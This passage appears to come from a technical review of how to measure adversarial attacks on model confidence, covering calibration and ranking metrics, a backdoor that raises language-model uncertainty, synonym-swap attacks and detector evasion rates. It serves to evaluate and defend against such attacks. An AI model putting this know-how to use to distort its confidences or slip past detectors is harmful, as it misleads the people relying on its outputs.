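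As an illustration, if operators recognised one confidence attack in 20 and disclosed one in five of those, only one attack in 100 would become public. After 50 attacks, there would still be a 61% chance that the public had heard of none. Such attacks may also be rare, because an attacker who can alter a model's inputs may prefer to change its answers directly.

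## Which measures of attack success fit the threat

Papers on misclassification attacks usually report a success rate, the share of right answers that the attack made wrong:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(\tilde{x}_i) \neq y_i\bigr]$$

Here $R$ is the set of inputs that the model answered correctly before the attack. An attack that preserves the model's answers scores zero on this measure by definition, even if it makes the model more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers.

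Several other measures are in use, and they can disagree about which of two attacks is worse.

### Did the answers stay the same?

The closest relative of the success rate is the answer-change rate:

$$\text{answer-change rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(\tilde{x}_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\bigr]$$

A confidence attack is meant to leave the model's answers unchanged, so the rate of changed answers should be zero. Papers should report this rate so that readers can check it, because accuracy can stay constant even when answers change. If the rate isn't zero, it helps to know how many of the changed answers were right before the attack, which Obadinma and Zhu report. Zeng and colleagues report only accuracy, which gives a minimum for the number of changed answers but no maximum.

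### How far did the confidences move?

Let $z_i$ be the confidence before the attack, $\tilde{z}_i$ the confidence after it, and $U$ the set of unchanged answers. The mean signed shift and the mean absolute shift are

$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U}(\tilde{z}_i - z_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U}|\tilde{z}_i - z_i|$$

The first gives the direction of the attack and the second its reach. Neither requires correct labels.

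Restricting the average to unchanged answers avoids comparing the confidence in "B" with the confidence in "C". But it also biases the average if many answers change, because the attack may have moved confidence furthest on the excluded questions. It also means that two attacks that change answers at different rates are compared on different sets of questions. These problems don't arise if the attacks change no answers.

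Both shifts have the same value for a move from 0.50 to 0.55 as for a move from 0.94 to 0.99, although the second move cuts the stated chance of error from 6% to 1%.

### Do the confidences still match the accuracy?

The change in ECE is the usual measure. In the signed version, the bins cancel:

$$\text{signed ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}$$

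If no answer changes, accuracy stays constant, and the change in signed ECE equals the mean signed shift with its sign reversed. A paper that reports both therefore gives the same information twice.

Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, proposed a measure without bins, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) calibration error. It sorts the answers from least to most confident and keeps a running total of the differences between correctness $c_i$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and confidence. The KS error is the furthest that this total gets from zero:

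$$\text{KS} = \max_{k}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c_i - z_i)\right|$$

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, or underconfident at every level, the KS error equals the ideal ECE, which is defined without bins. If the model is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, the errors partly cancel in the running total, so the KS error is smaller than the ideal ECE.

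The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

This version uses only the confidence in the model's answer. Lee and colleagues, like Galil and El-Yaniv, use a version that sums the squared errors over all classes, so their scores aren't comparable with those below.

### Do right answers still rank above wrong ones?

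The AUC of confidence for correctness is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a work on identifying molecules, notes that the AURC depends on the model's overall error rate and on the quality of its ranking. A confidence attack that changes no answers holds the error rate fixed, so any change in AURC comes from the ranking.

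Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that the AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. A mistake at rank 1 raises every $r_k$, especially when $k$ is small. Among 1,000 answers, it adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as a mistake at rank 500. They propose replacing $r_k$ with the share of *all* answers that are both wrong and among the $k$ most confident. Averaging that share over every $k$ gives the AUGRC, in which a mistake at rank 1 counts only twice as much as one at rank 500.

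The AUGRC has a simple formula for a model with accuracy $q$. Pick a random answer and use its confidence as the threshold. A wrong answer passes half the time if the threshold came from another wrong answer, and with probability $1 - \text{AUC}$ if it came from a right one. Therefore

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)\left[\frac{1-q}{2} + q\,(1-\text{AUC})\right]$$

At fixed accuracy, the AUGRC and the AUC always rank attacks by severity in the same order. Traub and colleagues criticise the AUC for ignoring accuracy, but that matters little when the attack can't change accuracy.

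For a system with a known threshold $t$, two simpler measures are available. One is the share of answers that cross the threshold in either direction. The other is the error among accepted answers, or selective risk:

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i > t]\,(1 - c_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i > t]}$$

### Scoring the two attacks

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, attack A lowered every confidence by 0.20, and attack B raised 60 wrong answers and lowered 60 right ones. These are their scores, with ties broken at random for the AURC and AUGRC:

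| Measure | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean signed shift | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Mean absolute shift | 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Answers that cross 0.9 | 0 | 80% | 12% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Signed ECE | 0 | +0.20 | 0 |
| KS error | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| AUC | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.389 |
| AURC | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
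| AUGRC | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Error above 0.9 | 5% | none accepted | 12.5% |
| Error among the most confident 80% | 5% | 5% | 12.5% |

Attack A has the larger shift because it moves the confidence of all 1,000 answers by 0.20, while attack B moves 120 answers by 0.25. Attack A also has the larger ECE because every answer's confidence ends up 0.20 below where it should be. But it leaves the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on how the answers are ordered by confidence, and subtracting the same amount from each keeps that order. Attack B does change the order, and the share of pairs in which a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one falls from 51% to zero.

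Which attack is worse depends on what the lender does with the numbers:

- If it sets interest rates by the predicted risk of default, attack A makes the average risk look like 30% instead of 10%, and good customers will go elsewhere. Attack B undercharges 60 bad borrowers and overcharges 60 good ones.
- If it lends above a fixed threshold of 0.9, attack A stops all lending. Attack B leaves it with 800 loans, of which 100 default instead of 40.
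- If it lends to the most confident 80% of cases, attack A has no effect at all and attack B does the same damage as before.

The choice of threshold can also reverse the result. At a threshold of 0.6, the lender accepts all 1,000 applicants before the attack, and 10% of them default. Attack A pushes the 200 riskiest below the threshold, which halves the error among accepted answers to 5%. Attack B moves nobody across 0.6, so it appears harmless. A paper that reports the error among accepted answers should also report how many answers were accepted, and use a threshold that an operator would choose in practice.

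The Brier score is harder to interpret because it combines two kinds of damage, which Emde and colleagues identify as calibration and refinement. The refinement part depends on how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of their numerical values. Attack A adds 0.040 to the Brier score, all of it calibration, so adding 0.20 back to every confidence would undo the damage. Attack B adds 0.030, of which 0.0225 is calibration and 0.0075 is refinement. Recalibration could remove the calibration part, but only with a method that can reverse the order of the two groups, which temperature scaling can't do.

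### Published results that a single measure gets wrong

An attack can do what the attacker wanted and still improve calibration. Obadinma and colleagues used an overconfidence attack on a vision transformer that classified Caltech-101 images. Its mean confidence rose from 0.825 to 0.881, and its ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.081. The transformer was right on 96.1% of the images, so it had been underconfident and the attack brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. The KS error fell by the same amount, from 0.136 to 0.079. (The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.)

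Emde and colleagues found a larger effect in an adversarially trained model on ImageNet, where an attack that raised the model's confidence reduced its calibration error from 9.03% to 0.91%. Calibration error alone would make this attack look like a good recalibration method. But a user with a fixed confidence threshold would accept more answers, including more wrong ones.

Low calibration error after an attack can also mean that accuracy has fallen along with confidence. This happened when Obadinma and colleagues took images prepared by attacking the vision transformer and passed them to an ensemble. The ensemble's KS error barely changed, from 0.015 to 0.014. The KS error is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, because the running total ends at that gap, so accuracy after the attack was within 0.014 of mean confidence. Given how far mean confidence fell, the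 attack must have made at least one answer in four wrong. The ECE gives a weaker lower limit of one in five.

Ratios can exaggerate the differences between models. The underconfidence attack raised ResNet-50's KS error on traffic signs from 0.008 to 0.390, a factor of 49. It raised the vision transformer's KS error on Caltech-101 from 0.136 to 0.426, a factor of about three. The absolute increases were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.29. The ratios differ mostly because ResNet-50 was better calibrated before the attack.

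Zeng and colleagues count any rise in uncertainty as a success for their backdoor, which is a weak test. They measured uncertainty in two ways and reported the lower of the two success rates. The first measure counts any increase in entropy, so a trigger that randomly nudged entropy up or down would score about 50%. The second uses conformal prediction, which returns a list of options long enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. An attack succeeds if the list gets longer, which is stricter, but one extra option is enough. For Mistral-7B on medical questions, the reported rate was 57.2%. Without a control or the average rise in entropy, it is hard to tell how much effect the trigger had.

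Averaging only over the questions an attack affected also overstates its effect. Obadinma and Zhu swapped synonyms into TruthfulQA questions and had Llama-3-8B answer step by step. The model's confidence fell by an average of 17.5 points on the affected questions, but only six of the 200 questions were affected, so its overall average confidence fell from 86.7% to 86.2%.

| Attack with synonym swaps on TruthfulQA | Questions affected | Drop on those questions, points | Drop over all questions, points |
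|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, step by step | 3% | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5, self-consistency | 41.5% | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The attack on Llama-3-8B lowered confidence three times as much as the attack on GPT-3.5 when measured only on affected questions, but about a fifth as much when measured over all questions. Obadinma and Zhu report both figures and the share of questions affected, so readers can compare the two measures. A paper that gave only the first figure would mislead readers about which attack had the larger overall effect.

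A measure can also use the wrong numbers. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a version of SelectiveNet built on a ResNet18, either directly through the output that holds answers back or indirectly through the softmax. With changes of at most 0.0005, the direct attack raised the error rate of the accepted answers from 0.12% to 0.59%, and the indirect attack raised it to 0.56%. The damage was almost equal, but the Brier score rose about 60% more with the indirect attack (from 0.083 to 0.114) than with the direct one (from 0.083 to 0.102). The Brier score is calculated from the class probabilities, which SelectiveNet ignores when it holds answers back.

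A stronger attack on the VGG16 version got almost every mistake past the filter and raised the error rate among accepted answers from 0.67% to 8.29%. The Brier score rose from 0.105 to 0.181, but that change alone doesn't show that the filter had stopped working.

### How bins and sample size affect ECE

The same answers can have quite different ECEs. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for verbal confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. GPT-5.2's favourite was 95, which it gave 42% of the time. When so many answers share a few values, it matters a great deal where one bin ends and the next begins. These are the ECEs for one set of GPT-5.2's answers to 1,000 general-knowledge questions:

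| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 10 of equal width | 0.082 |
| 15 of equal width | 0.095 |
| 20 of equal width | 0.102 |
| 10 with equal numbers of answers | 0.051 |

The highest value is twice the lowest, even though nobody had attacked the model. A paper that changed its binning between the before and after measurements could report the resulting difference as the effect of an attack.

Wide bins hide errors that go in opposite directions. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that binning can only lower the apparent calibration error, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel. With two bins that meet at 0.5, Attack B's errors cancel completely. All 1,000 answers fall in the upper bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0 instead of 0.12. Attack A still has an ECE of 0.20 with two bins, because all its errors go in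 the same direction.

Narrow bins have the opposite weakness, because tiny changes in confidence can produce a large ECE. Suppose an attacker only raises the confidence of the 60 wrong answers at 0.70 to 0.701. With ten bins of equal width, and 0.70 belonging to the lower bin, those 60 answers move into a bin of their own and leave behind the 140 right answers at 0.70. The ECE jumps from 0 to 0.084, although the mean absolute shift in confidence is 0.00006 and the Brier score is still 0.080 to three decimal places.

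More bins also require more labels. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* gives the strength of the signal in a calibration test, for small errors of size $\varepsilon$, as roughly

$$\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{2N}}$$

for $n$ labelled answers and $N$ bins. Going from 10 bins to 40 doubles the number of labels needed, and looking for an error half as large quadruples it.

Small samples inflate the ECE because chance differences between accuracy and confidence count as errors in either direction. The unattacked model in the 1,000-answer example is perfectly calibrated, but its expected ECE would be about 0.01 on a fresh sample of 1,000 answers and about 0.03 on a sample of 100. Comparing the same questions before and after an attack removes some of this noise, since the same answers are right both times.

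Better estimators help, but their guarantees are limited. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts an earlier proof to show that, without assumptions about the data, no method can reliably estimate a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For any method, there is some distribution of data on which its average result is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is a confidence inside the range the model uses. At $c = 0.5$, this bound is 0.125, and more data doesn't reduce it.

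Their alternative sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies the error $c_i - z_i$ of each answer by that of its neighbour:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(c_i - z_i)(c_{i+1} - z_{i+1})$$

If the model is calibrated, the products of neighbouring errors average zero. If it is overconfident at some level, neighbouring errors there tend to both be negative, which makes their product positive. This method needs no bins, and on average it never overstates the squared ECE. It can understate the squared ECE if the model switches between overconfidence and underconfidence many times along the scale. By Chatterjee and Barber's formula, an attacker would need about a hundred such switches to hide a squared error of 0.1 from a test with 1,000 labels.

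### The worst case over all attacks

All of these measures score a particular attack, so a low score may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. The worst-case limits from Emde and colleagues (ICLR 2025) avoid this problem because they cover every change to the inputs up to a given size.

They start with randomised smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies per image in their main tests. This gives two guarantees for any change smaller than $R$. The answer stays the same, and the confidence stays between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The worst Brier score follows directly, because the attacker does best by pushing right answers down to $l_i$ and wrong ones up to $u_i$:

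$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i^2\right]$$

If an attacker could move each confidence in the 1,000-answer example by at most 0.05, the worst Brier score would be 0.099, up from 0.080. With ten bins, each including its upper edge, the worst ECE would be 0.21. Moving all the confidences by 0.05 in the same direction would produce an ECE of only 0.05. The worst case is much higher because the attacker can sort right and wrong answers into different bins.

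The table gives the results for smoothed models on CIFAR-10. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. A change of size 1.00, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each pixel value by about 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which a right answer is guaranteed. "Calibration training" is Emde and colleagues' defence, which trains the model on attacks against its calibration. For each size, the table shows the better result from its two variants.

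| Largest change | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE, adversarial training | Worst ECE, calibration training | Worst Brier, adversarial training | Worst Brier, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.081 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 | 0.289 | 0.194 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 | 0.363 | 0.249 |

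Calibration training made a considerable difference for large changes but little for small ones. The effect was marginal on ImageNet. The two worst-case measures gave nearly the same ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

The Brier limit is exact given the confidence limits it starts from. The ECE limit is approximate, and a search that misses the true maximum makes the model look safer than it is. Emde and colleagues' search found values up to about 0.2 higher than a simpler method did. Both limits cover only inputs whose answers are guaranteed not to change, which excludes many pictures when the allowed changes are largest. They apply to small numerical changes, such as changes to pixels, and don't cover reworded prompts or poisoned training.

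The worst case is the better guide for choosing between models because it doesn't depend on an attacker's skill. But it overestimates what a real attacker will achieve, since it assumes the attacker knows the right answers and can alter every input.

### What to report

No single number covers what an attacker, an operator and a user each need to know. A useful report of a confidence attack would answer five questions:

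| Question | Measure | Correct labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the answers stay the same? | Answer-change rate, separately for right and wrong answers | Only for the separate rates |
| How far did the attack reach? | Mean signed and absolute shift over all unchanged answers, and the share that moved | No |
| Do the numbers still match the accuracy? | Change in ECE, with the bins and sample size, plus the Brier score or KS error | Yes |
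| Did decisions get worse? | AUC or AUGRC, plus coverage and error among accepted answers at a realistic threshold | Yes |
| Would anyone have noticed? | Detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate | No |

When a model samples its replies at random, researchers should report the shift alongside a control in which they ask the unaltered question the same number of times.

The last row specifies a detection rate because two high AUCs can correspond to very different detection rates. Against Obadinma and colleagues' black-box attacks on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector had AUCs of 0.998 for misclassification and 0.902 for underconfidence. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% on clean images would catch about 96% of the misclassification attacks but only 31% of the underconfidence attacks.

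The detection rate should also cover only inputs that the attack affected, for example those whose confidence moved by at least ten points. Otherwise, inputs on which the attack had no effect could count as evasions.

The two most detailed studies of images each cover only part of this list. Galil and El-Yaniv measured ranking and the error among accepted answers but didn't test detectors. Obadinma and colleagues tested detectors, but their main results measure calibration rather than ranking. Their detector tests therefore don't show whether the attacks that most harm selective prediction are also the hardest to detect.
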